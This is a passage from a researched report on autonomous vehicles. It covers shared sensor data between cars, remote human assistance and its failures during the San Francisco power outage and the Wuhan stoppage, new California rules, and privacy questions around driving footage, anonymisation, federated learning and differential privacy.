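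Ning and colleagues' roundabout study is more relevant because it counts the moments when a car lacks information about someone who could cross its path. But hidden road users are common, and they are dangerous because the car can't see them. Sharing finished detections may help very little with objects that are rare in the training data, such as a sofa on the road, because a roadside unit's detector can miss them just as a car's can.

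### False and mistaken objects

A connected car can brake for an object that isn't there because another vehicle or a roadside sensor reported it. The false report may be deliberate, or it may come from a fault such as a badly calibrated lidar.

The harm from faulty messages depends on how the receiver combines information from different sources. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), the receiver kept the strongest evidence from any source. Lost and late messages did little harm because it could still use its other sources. But when messages were out of date or contradicted each other, its detection score fell from 95.8 to 14.0, because it kept false objects reported by one source even when the others didn't detect them.

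Zhao and colleagues found almost the opposite in simulation. When they added heavy random noise to one partner's features, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points because other vehicles had the same objects in view. Filters meant to exclude untrustworthy partners lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points, because most of the partners they blocked were honest. Random noise is a mild test, however. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attacker who plans a sequence of small changes to the reported positions of objects. The changes escape anomaly detection and can lead the receiving car to drive unsafely. Checking individual objects catches this attack better than checking the data as a whole.

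Another defence, which *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (2026) mentions, is to look for a consensus among the participants. This works when several of them can see the same object, such as a lorry in the middle of a junction. But sharing is most valuable when only one participant can see a hidden pedestrian, so no other can confirm its report. In Ning and colleagues' data, roughly a quarter of the objects were visible to only one roadside unit, even with eight units around one roundabout. Digital signatures can prove who sent a message, but not that the sender's sensors were right.

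A car could reasonably slow down for a pedestrian reported only in a message, until its own sensors confirm the report or rule it out. It should be much more reluctant to speed up because of a message that the road is empty. An attacker sending false messages could then still cause delays, but would find it harder to cause a crash.

### Fleet-wide warnings

A flood or a closed lane usually lasts for hours, so a warning that arrives minutes late can still be useful. It can be sent to a whole fleet over the ordinary mobile network, and roadside units can also broadcast it, according to *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026). The table is a judgement about which kind of message would have helped in the incidents that led to recalls and investigations.

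| Incident | Instant sharing | Slower warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Little help, since the car had detected the water | Yes, if someone had reported the flood first |
| Closed freeway lanes | Little help if the signs and cones were in view | Yes |
| Police-directed junction | Only if another car could interpret the officer's signals | Only by keeping cars away |
| Stopped school buses | Yes, if the bus broadcast that its stop arm was out | No, because buses keep moving |
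| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | Yes, if the vehicle ahead had a radio | Perhaps, for fog or dust |

In most of Waymo's incidents, nothing blocked the vehicle's view of the danger. A second view of the same traffic cones, from another vehicle or a roadside sensor, would not correct a misreading or a wrong response.

Warnings look more promising for the freeway closures. When seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes on one day, a warning after the first might have kept the other six out. But a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone can't report one, so the warning would have to come from the road authority, the police or staff monitoring the fleet. The car that reached the flooded road, by contrast, could have alerted the rest of the fleet even though it made a mistake itself.

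An out-of-date warning usually causes only a detour. The greater danger is that engineers come to rely on the warnings and treat a road without one as open, when the first vehicle to reach a new closure will have had no warning.

### Why benefits depend on how many vehicles take part

If cars share data only with each other, both the car in danger and a car with a better view need the equipment. When a fraction p of vehicles has it, the chance that any two given vehicles both have it is p². Sharing should therefore leave roughly 1 − p² of the risk from hidden road users.

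*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated this risk from recordings of real traffic in four Chinese cities and from Waymo's public data. Its measure adds up the time one road user is hidden from another, giving more weight when the two are close together and moving fast relative to each other. The last column shows the range across 12 settings for the riskiest tenth of cases.

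| Vehicles connected | Risk left, 1 − p² | Risk left, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | 85–93% |
| 50% | 75% | 65–82% |
| 75% | 44% | 35–64% |
| 90% | 19% | 16–42% |

On one large road corridor, about 6% of vehicles were connected, according to a study that Zhao and colleagues cite. At that level, the chance that two vehicles chosen at random are both connected is less than half a percent.

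Wang and colleagues propose that connected cars also broadcast warnings to vehicles that can only receive. They calculated that risk fell more when 25% of vehicles broadcast to all the others than when 75% broadcast only to each other. The calculation assumes that every other vehicle has a receiver, that messages arrive instantly and that drivers act on them. Receivers are much cheaper than lidar, but someone still has to install them. A roadside unit also reduces the need for equipped vehicles, because at its junction only the car in danger needs a radio.

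The US national plan aims to equip a quarter of traffic-light junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas to communicate with vehicles by 2028, and reports about $200 million of active projects, according to Zhao and colleagues. Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips* reports that the US, the EU, China and India are settling on frequencies around 5.9 GHz, while Japan uses 760 MHz. US regulators reserved 30 MHz of the 5.9 GHz band and chose C-V2X, a cellular technology, in rules adopted in 2024. The EU set aside a wider band in 2020 without choosing a technology, so European cars with Wi-Fi-based radios can't communicate directly with cars that use C-V2X. China assigned 20 MHz to C-V2X in 2018.

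China is moving fastest towards compulsory equipment. A draft standard published in July 2026 would require C-V2X radios in all new commercial coaches and lorries, starting 25 months after the standard takes effect, according to RFID世界网's *C-V2X强制国标要来了* (2026). An unnamed industry source cited in the article says that work has begun on a mandate for vehicles more generally. The 2027 edition of China's new-car safety ratings will include C-V2X tests, one of them with a crossing vehicle hidden from view.

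Lorries are a sensible place to start because they block so much of other drivers' view. But the draft rule, as reported, requires a radio but not a lidar. A lorry with only the radio could broadcast its own position, but not that of a pedestrian stepping out in front of it.

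## Remote human help and what happens when the network fails

Robotaxis already depend on human help delivered over a network. When the driving software can't resolve a question about a scene, it can send it to a remote assistant, who views the car's live sensor data and may be thousands of miles away when answering. Seven US companies answered questions about this work from Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, but they withheld some of the most important figures.

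### Advice and remote driving

Waymo's assistants do tasks as simple as checking whether a car is empty or clean, and answer questions about the scene, such as whether a traffic light is red. In harder cases they suggest a path round an obstacle. The software checks this path against its sensor data and can delay or reject it. Waymo's letter to the senator describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. May Mobility's assistants can also approve a manoeuvre that the car has proposed but that is outside its pre-approved behaviour. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares the job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human driver.

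In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over the network. That person sees a slightly delayed picture, and each command takes time to reach the car. The Office of Senator Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Remote advice can take longer to arrive because the car keeps driving itself in the meantime.

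| Company | Where assistants work | One-way network delay | Direct control of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | None |
| Zoox | US | At worst 333 ms | None |
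| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | None |

Waymo built a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, its staff had used the tool only in training.

### How many assistants there are

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants take the next request from a common pool rather than watching particular cars, so the ratio mainly determines how many cars can get help at once. About 2% of the fleet could.

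The fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. If Waymo had hired nobody since February, each assistant would have had about 60 cars. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile over time and that it adjusts staffing to match, but it keeps the official ratio confidential.

Waymo says a remote assistant answers in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time needed to look at the scene. Difficult cases may take longer than average because the assistant has much more to work out.

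### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that a robotaxi with remote assistance is safe only if four things go right. The software has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and give a correct answer.

Cars have difficulty recognising when they need help because neural networks tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar things, as the anomaly tests showed. If Waymo's cars entered the freeway construction zones because their software didn't recognise the zones, nothing would have triggered a request to a remote assistant, so the assistant's skill would have made no difference.

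Live images may not be enough to understand a scene, because the important event may already be over. Koopman's examples include a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile back, and a person lying on the ground who may have tripped or been hit. After a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had already walked to the side of the road, so the car could move safely. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the software pulled the car over by itself without recognising that a woman was underneath it.

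The tightest limit on remote help is time. Koopman thinks an assistant may need tens of seconds to make sense of a complex scene. A car travelling at 13 metres a second (about 29 miles per hour) covers 130 metres in ten seconds, but could stop in about 26 metres on a dry road. An assistant can therefore help a car that has stopped or is crawling, but can't help it avoid a collision. Waymo agrees, and says it didn't design its requests for help to prevent collisions. In Santa Monica, the car braked on its own and the assistant started work afterwards.

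Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines partly because of the longer network delay. A car at the same speed travels 2.6 metres during the extra 100 milliseconds each way, which matters little compared with the 130 metres it travels while the assistant thinks. The office also objects that these assistants hold Philippine driving licences and not American ones. That objection is harder to dismiss, although Waymo trains them in local road rules.

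Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department told a city hearing in March 2026 that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled Waymo, so firefighters have to do it, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

A remote assistant can also be wrong. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an assistant working in Novi answered "No" to the car's question about active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, it was a clear day, the bus's red lights were strobing, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, so the software had responded correctly before it asked for help.

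Investigators haven't yet explained why the assistant gave that answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence and whether the images were out of date. The assistant was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff is an unlikely explanation. A long network delay is also unlikely, because the car had been standing in front of the bus while other vehicles passed it.

The wrong "no" sent an empty car past children who were boarding, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting until the bus left. Waymo could reasonably require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a stopped school bus.

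### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. It sometimes also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

This worked at first. As the outage continued into the evening, the cars met more dark junctions and sent more requests, and the assistants fell behind, Waymo's Chinmay Jain explained at the March hearing (covered by The Voice of San Francisco). Cars waited in place for answers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

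Waymo's data include nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Other accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car may have stopped several times. Waymo says its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. These figures suggest about one long stoppage for every four or five signals crossed, though some cars were probably just stuck in traffic.

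Some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately.

The stalled cars also got in the way of emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In January, Waymo told state regulators of a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. The city's transportation authority later counted at least three such cars, which delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation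 fire that had caused the outage (SFCTA, 2026).

Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Staff or tow trucks had to collect about 60 of them, and first responders moved two.

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many staff it had added or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

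Sending fewer requests is probably the right fix for dark signals, because the cars seem to have handled most of them well. But the software now makes more of these decisions without a human check, and the December crossings don't fully show how well it does alone, because assistants had confirmed some of them.

The repair also covers only one of the events that can stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, Waymos caught in San Francisco's holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

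### Why a surge overwhelms the assistants

The average number of busy assistants equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes one minute. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keep 50 assistants busy on average. If the requests arrive at random, a staff of 70 can answer all but about one in 200 immediately.

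If something unusual makes every car send a request every five minutes, the cars need 600 assistants. The 70 on duty can finish only 70 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars gets an answer about once every 43 minutes and spends most of that time standing still.

| Requests per car | Assistants needed | With 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 50 | Hardly any waiting |
| One every 30 minutes | 100 | Queue grows |
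| One every five minutes | 600 | One answer per car every 43 minutes |

These numbers are illustrative. The December outage affected only one city, and Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. But cars in other cities share the same pool of assistants, so a surge in San Francisco could also delay answers in Phoenix.

Companies can't realistically keep 600 people on duty in case of a bad evening. They can call in extra staff, but that takes time, and the queue in this example gets long within minutes. Reducing the number of requests or taking cars off the road before the queue forms helps more. Koopman also wants companies to plan now for hurricanes and earthquakes, even if they haven't been through one.

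### The companies' reply

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. They generally describe remote help as advisory, and under SAE's definitions they are right that the car is doing the driving. Waymo adds that its software often requests help when it could confidently proceed without an answer. In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide.

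The ability to refuse advice is a safeguard when the car has its own evidence. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the lidar detects the cyclist and the software can reject the path. The safeguard is much weaker when the assistant answers a factual question that the software couldn't settle. In Austin, the software had no firm conclusion about the bus's signals to set against the assistant's "No". Koopman similarly argues that a car that has asked whether a traffic light is red can't be expected to notice a wrong answer before it drives into the junction.

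The December outage is also hard to reconcile with the idea that help is optional. Cars stood in traffic waiting for answers they didn't need to proceed safely. Waymo can fairly say that the software was too cautious, not unable to drive, and the update was meant to correct this, but the service depended on the assistants that evening, whatever their formal role.

Every company refused to disclose how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does, which would be the most useful figure. Waymo calls it a trade secret. The published numbers set only a loose upper limit. In February, Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour, and 70 assistants working without a break could answer 4,200 one-minute requests an hour. That would be about one answer every six miles, and the true rate may be far lower.

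### When the car loses its connection

If a Waymo can't keep a stable connection, the software is supposed to continue driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If one of the company's assistance centres fails, another takes over its requests. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's lorries, the lorry is designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Zoox says its robotaxis can pull over without any connection. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that leaves as little danger as possible when the trip can't continue.

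Whether it is safe for a driverless car to stop depends on where it stops. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that they did not pull over and that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads.

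In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger described spending nearly two hours on a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. Calls to the number on the car's screen kept getting cut off. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions and a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops.

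Police didn't say whether the network or something else failed, so Wuhan isn't firm evidence about lost connections. It does show that a stop designed for one faulty car can become dangerous when a whole fleet does it. A driver approaching at 50 miles per hour needs nearly 60 metres to stop on a dry road, and a lorry in front can hide a stationary car until the last moment.

Pulling over has its own risks, as the Cruise crash showed, and a car may find no free space if dozens of others are also looking for one. An earthquake could cut both the power and the mobile network. Cars would then reach traffic lights that are out and be unable to contact a remote assistant, so extra staff would not help.

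### What regulators now require

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The dispatcher in December waited more than 50 minutes. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

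That order reaches the cars over a network, so it won't work on a car that has lost its connection. For such cases, the rules also require that first responders be able to override the system and move the car manually. Remote assistants must meet new licensing and training standards. Companies must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how they come to a controlled stop if they can't reach one. If a company doesn't meet the requirements, the DMV can now limit its fleet size, area, speed or hours, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

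Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The US has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey's office says he has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation.

California also requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company were stuck at the same time. But the definition, quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, then continues by itself, doesn't count.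 Of the nearly 1,600 long stoppages in San Francisco, companies would have had to report only about 60.

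## Privacy and the collection of driving data

When a robotaxi gets stuck or asks a remote assistant for help, its cameras also record the people around it. Engineers want to keep such recordings because they show situations that the software handles badly. That suggests an argument that less privacy would mean fewer failures:

1. Rare events turn up only if many cars record many miles.
2. The recordings must be detailed enough to show people, number plates and places.
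3. Companies must keep the recordings and pool them.
4. Training on the recordings fixes the failures.

If all of this is right, every limit on recording leaves some faults unrepaired, and people may get hurt. There is good evidence for wide recording, but much weaker evidence that companies need to keep everything, that they need people's faces, or that training reliably fixes the failures.

### How much footage engineers need

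A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would encounter a hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles about every 25 weeks. A hundred test cars driving 1,000 miles a week each would encounter it about once every 19 years.

A car can watch for rare events without sending everything to its maker. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* says that the company's cars process camera images on board by default and that clips for training last at most 30 seconds. Such a clip may take up several megabytes, according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*. If less than 1% of a fleet's data is helpful, as Motional's chief executive said in remarks reported by Tech Brew, a perfect filter in the car could delete the rest before anyone saw it.

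Real filters find only what someone has thought to look for. When engineers discover a new fault, the footage they need may have looked ordinary at the time. This is the best reason for keeping a large archive, but it is weaker for common situations, because engineers can also send the cars a new filter and wait. At four million miles a week, a situation that occurs once per million miles would appear about four times a week, so the archive would save little time. For one that occurs once per 100 million miles, it could save years. A company could therefore delete footage of school buses fairly quickly and keep its only clip of a collapsed bridge.

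Filtering reduces the amount of footage much more than it reduces the intrusion on privacy. A good filter selects crashes, falls, arguments and people behaving strangely, which are the moments people would least want strangers to watch.

Collecting the right footage doesn't guarantee that a problem gets fixed. Waymo gathered data from real school buses in Austin, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterwards. Yu and colleagues argue that reasoning is replacing perception as the main obstacle in rare situations, although they don't claim that perception is solved. If they are right, more footage of an officer's raised hand may help less than a better model of what the officer wants.

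Tesla can draw on millions of customers' cars, while Waymo runs the leading driverless service with a few thousand robotaxis. This suggests that having the most footage isn't enough, although the two companies also use different sensors, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of data.

### What the companies collect

The table compares what three companies say they record. WeRide is a Chinese robotaxi operator based in Guangzhou.

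| Service | Inside the car | Outside the car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | Video during trips; sound during support calls or if the rider turns on the microphones | Camera, lidar and radar data, which may include faces and plates |
| Tesla owners' cars | Camera off until the owner enables a feature that uses it | Training clips if the owner agrees; crash clips automatically |
| Tesla robotaxis | Camera and microphone off until needed, but on by default for early-access riders | Training clips and crash clips |
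| WeRide robotaxis | Video and voice, as a condition of using the service | Not covered in the rider policy |

The details come from Waymo's policy as updated on 25 August 2026, Tesla's notice to owners, Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* and WeRide's *Privacy Policy for Personal Information Protection*.

The safety argument applies to the outside cameras. Video of a passenger does not help a car recognise a flooded road, though it can help staff respond to an emergency. Baidu's customer service gave safety and the supervision of testing as reasons for the cameras inside its robotaxis, according to Pandaily's *Apollo Go Responds to In-Car Surveillance Cameras*. According to TechSpot, Waymo said in 2025 that it was developing a way for riders to opt out of having their data used for machine learning, and that it had no plans to use the data for targeted ads. Waymo does use other information,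 such as riders' frequent destinations, to personalise what they see, including ads.

Bystanders have the least choice about being recorded. A Tesla owner can refuse to share training clips, but nobody asks the pedestrians in those clips for permission. Tesla marks its test cars and publishes the *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) for people who encounter them. Other recording is harder to notice. Uber's *Responsibly collecting roadway data* describes mounting cameras on regular vehicles that other operators own and drive, to gather footage for developing self-driving technology.

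Waymo offers a form for people without an account who want to see or delete their data. To fulfill a request from a passer-by, the company would have to find that person in an enormous archive. Unless the person remembers the time and place, the obvious way is to search for their face, which would require more intrusive software than Waymo needs for driving.

### How recordings and driving data have been misused

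In April 2023 Reuters reported, based on interviews with nine former employees, that Tesla staff had shared customers' recordings in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. One clip showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a car hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla described such recordings as anonymous, but seven of the former employees said their software could show where a recording had been made, which could reveal where an owner lived. A Tesla owner sued the company the same month, according to a TFLcar headline.

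The Mozilla Foundation describes a second breach in May, when a whistleblower gave a German newspaper more than 100 gigabytes of confidential Tesla files, some containing sensitive customer data. The whistleblower alleged that Tesla had played down problems with its Autopilot system.

Police also want footage from driverless cars. A San Francisco police training document that Motherboard published in 2022 told officers that the cars record their surroundings continuously and could help investigations. Bloomberg reported the next year that police in California and Arizona had used search warrants to get video from Waymo. In 2025 Los Angeles police published a Waymo's recording of a hit-and-run. Catching a hit-and-run driver is a benefit, but a company that keeps footage to train its cars also keeps a record of who was on the street.

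How well a privacy policy protects personal data from government requests depends partly on small differences in wording. In one part of its policy, Waymo says it may disclose personal data to comply with a "governmental request", while in others it refers to "enforceable" requests. According to Axios' *Tesla ranks poorly on protecting customers' data, report finds* (2023), a Mozilla study of 25 car brands found that 56% would share data with law enforcement after an informal request and 84% shared or sold personal data.

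General Motors (GM) is the best-documented seller of such data. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, accused the company of selling precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles without properly informing drivers or getting their consent. According to the law firm Hunton, the data included every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. Consumer reporting agencies compiled it into reports, which insurers used to set rates and deny cover.

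The FTC has since finalised an order that bans GM from giving location and driving data to those agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as helping emergency services.

Engineers also use hard braking to find edge cases, since a sudden stop may mean that a child ran into the road. To improve the software, they need the video and the car's movements, but not the driver's name. The insurer does need the name. A rule against linking driving data to drivers' names would therefore have prevented most of the harm in the GM case without making the data less useful for safety.

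### What blurring faces costs

Blurring is the most common protection for people outside the car. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) tested whether it makes images less useful for training. They altered the people in training images, trained networks to find and outline objects, and tested the networks on unaltered images. The table shows average precision for people on two sets of street images.

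| Change to the training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Faces blurred | 34.9 | 31.7 |
| Faces replaced with synthetic ones | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Whole bodies blurred | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Whole bodies replaced with synthetic ones | 20.3 | 12.8 |

Blurring faces made almost no difference, while blurring whole bodies made the networks nearly useless for detecting people. One reason face blurring had so little effect is that few faces were visible. The face detector found 4,456 faces among 17,919 people in Cityscapes, and only 687 among 9,954 in BDD100K. The rest were too far away, turned away or missed, so blurring didn't change them. This is typical of driving, but it means the experiment provides little evidence about pedestrians close to the car. On everyday photographs, where faces are larger and more common, blurring them reduced a score for locating people's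 joints from 65.2 to 53.5. Replacing them with synthetic faces reduced it only to 60.6.

Anonymising images also had little effect on detection in other driving datasets. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023) found that blurring faces or replacing them with synthetic ones caused no statistically significant loss in performance for two detectors. In *R-LiViT* (2025), which used roadside cameras, one detector scored 37.65 at detecting people when trained on original images and 37.55 when trained on anonymised ones.

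Some evidence suggests a greater loss for pedestrians. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (Chen, Eberhardinger and Maucher, 2026) reviews a 2022 experiment that also used Cityscapes. In that experiment, blurring or cropping out faces and plates made segmentation significantly worse for people but hardly affected it for vehicles. Synthetic replacements avoided most of the loss. The two experiments used different tasks and networks, which may explain why their results differ. A developer would be wise to check results for pedestrians separately before relying on the average.

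*Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that an older method of replacing whole bodies to anonymize people made a detector less precise, while a newer diffusion method did not.

A face also shows which way a person is looking, which can help a car predict whether they will step into the road. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, compared a network's estimates of body pose on anonymised images with its estimates on the originals. With blurred heads, the match was 54.1% on the team's recordings and 39.9% on a public test set, PP4AV. With synthetic heads that faced the same way as the originals, it rose to 79.6% and 68.3%. The network had not been trained on blurred images, so training it on them might recover some of the loss.

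Anonymisation software also misses some faces and number plates. EgoBlur, a freely available tool, protected only 43% of faces and 41% of plates on the team's recordings at its default setting. Buettner and colleagues' own method protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates on the PP4AV dataset. At that rate, 22,000 of every million faces would remain exposed. The method takes about three seconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so a 30-second clip at ten frames a second would need 15 minutes. That is acceptable for a few selected clips but far too slow for everything a fleet records.

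Realistic synthetic faces can still reveal the identity of the people whose faces they replace. When Buettner and colleagues reproduced an earlier synthetic method, face recognition matched 65% of the altered faces to the correct original among 225 candidates. It matched 6% of the synthetic heads made with their own method and 4% of blurred ones. People may also be recognisable from their clothes, their walk or the house they are leaving, so footage with blurred faces still needs protection.

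None of these experiments tested rare situations, such as an officer directing traffic or a person in a wheelchair. A sensible compromise would be to blur faces by default and keep a few originals, with tightly restricted access, for cases where the direction of someone's gaze matters.

### Training on the cars themselves

With federated learning, a company doesn't need to collect the images at all. It sends the current network to many cars, and each car trains its copy on its own recordings and returns the new parameters. The company then averages them:

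θ = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k

where θ_k stands for the parameters from car k, n_k is the number of examples that car used and n is the total. The company sends the result back to the cars and repeats the process.

In federated learning, if one car in 10,000 has recorded a loose tyre and all the cars have equal amounts of data, that car's parameters get a weight of 0.01%. The tyre is just as rare in a central archive, but engineers can find it there, search for similar images and train on them more often. They can't run such searches in federated learning because there is no central archive.

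The lack of labels is an even bigger obstacle. If a car's network mistakes a tyre for a patch of tar, the car can't supply the correct label, and no human annotator sees the image. Some tasks avoid this problem because the recording contains the answer. For example, a car can predict where a cyclist will go, then check a few seconds later where the cyclist went. Federated learning is therefore better suited to prediction than to recognising strange objects.

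Cars also collect very different data. *Federated Learning-based Semantic Segmentation for Lane and Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that some drive mainly in cities and others in the country. As a result, the averaged network may learn more slowly and do badly on the roads that some cars use.

Better algorithms can help with uneven data. *You Are Your Own Best Teacher* (2025) reports a federated method that outperformed central training on long-tailed data in which the most common class had about 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Driving data can be much more uneven. In nuScenes, cars outnumber ambulances by about 10,000 to one, and the rarest road hazards don't appear at all.

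The parameters can also leak what the cars recorded. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the gradients a participant shares. Cryptography can prevent this by revealing only the sum of many cars' updates. But the company then can't inspect any individual car's update, even if that update contains the first sign of a new hazard or comes from an attacker.

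### Why differential privacy conflicts with learning rare events

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee against such leaks. It requires that adding or removing any one record hardly changes the result of training. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training method and O any set of possible trained models. The method is differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ

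where δ is a tiny allowance and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Let O be the set of models that would handle an overturned horse trailer correctly. Suppose that ε is 1 and that training without any recording of such a trailer gives a 1% chance of a model in O. Ignoring δ, adding one recording can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, however clearly it shows the trailer. The second, third and fourth recordings each multiply this limit by e. The limit rises more slowly from the fifth on, because the guarantee also covers the models outside O, and each recording can divide the chance of getting one of those by at most e.

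| Recordings of the hazard | Highest possible chance of learning it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 83% |

A method that protects every record must therefore prevent the network from learning much from an event recorded only once. This conflict between privacy and learning largely disappears if the fleet has recorded the same kind of hazard often enough. However, these figures are upper limits, and real training may need far more examples.

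DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, modifies gradient descent by shortening any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length and adding random noise to the sum. Examples that the network gets badly wrong tend to have the longest gradients, so theirs are shortened the most. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simple network DP-SGD makes the error on rare examples significantly larger than the overall error. Experiments in the paper confirmed the effect on handwritten digits and small photographs, but did not include driving data. Feldman had reached a similar, more general conclusion, and found that the loss of accuracy can be greater for smaller subgroups.

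*Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* (2025) reports that adding noise to the gradients in one federated study of vehicle movements reduced accuracy from 87.76% to 77.55%. This is the average loss, and the theory predicts a larger one for unusual movements.

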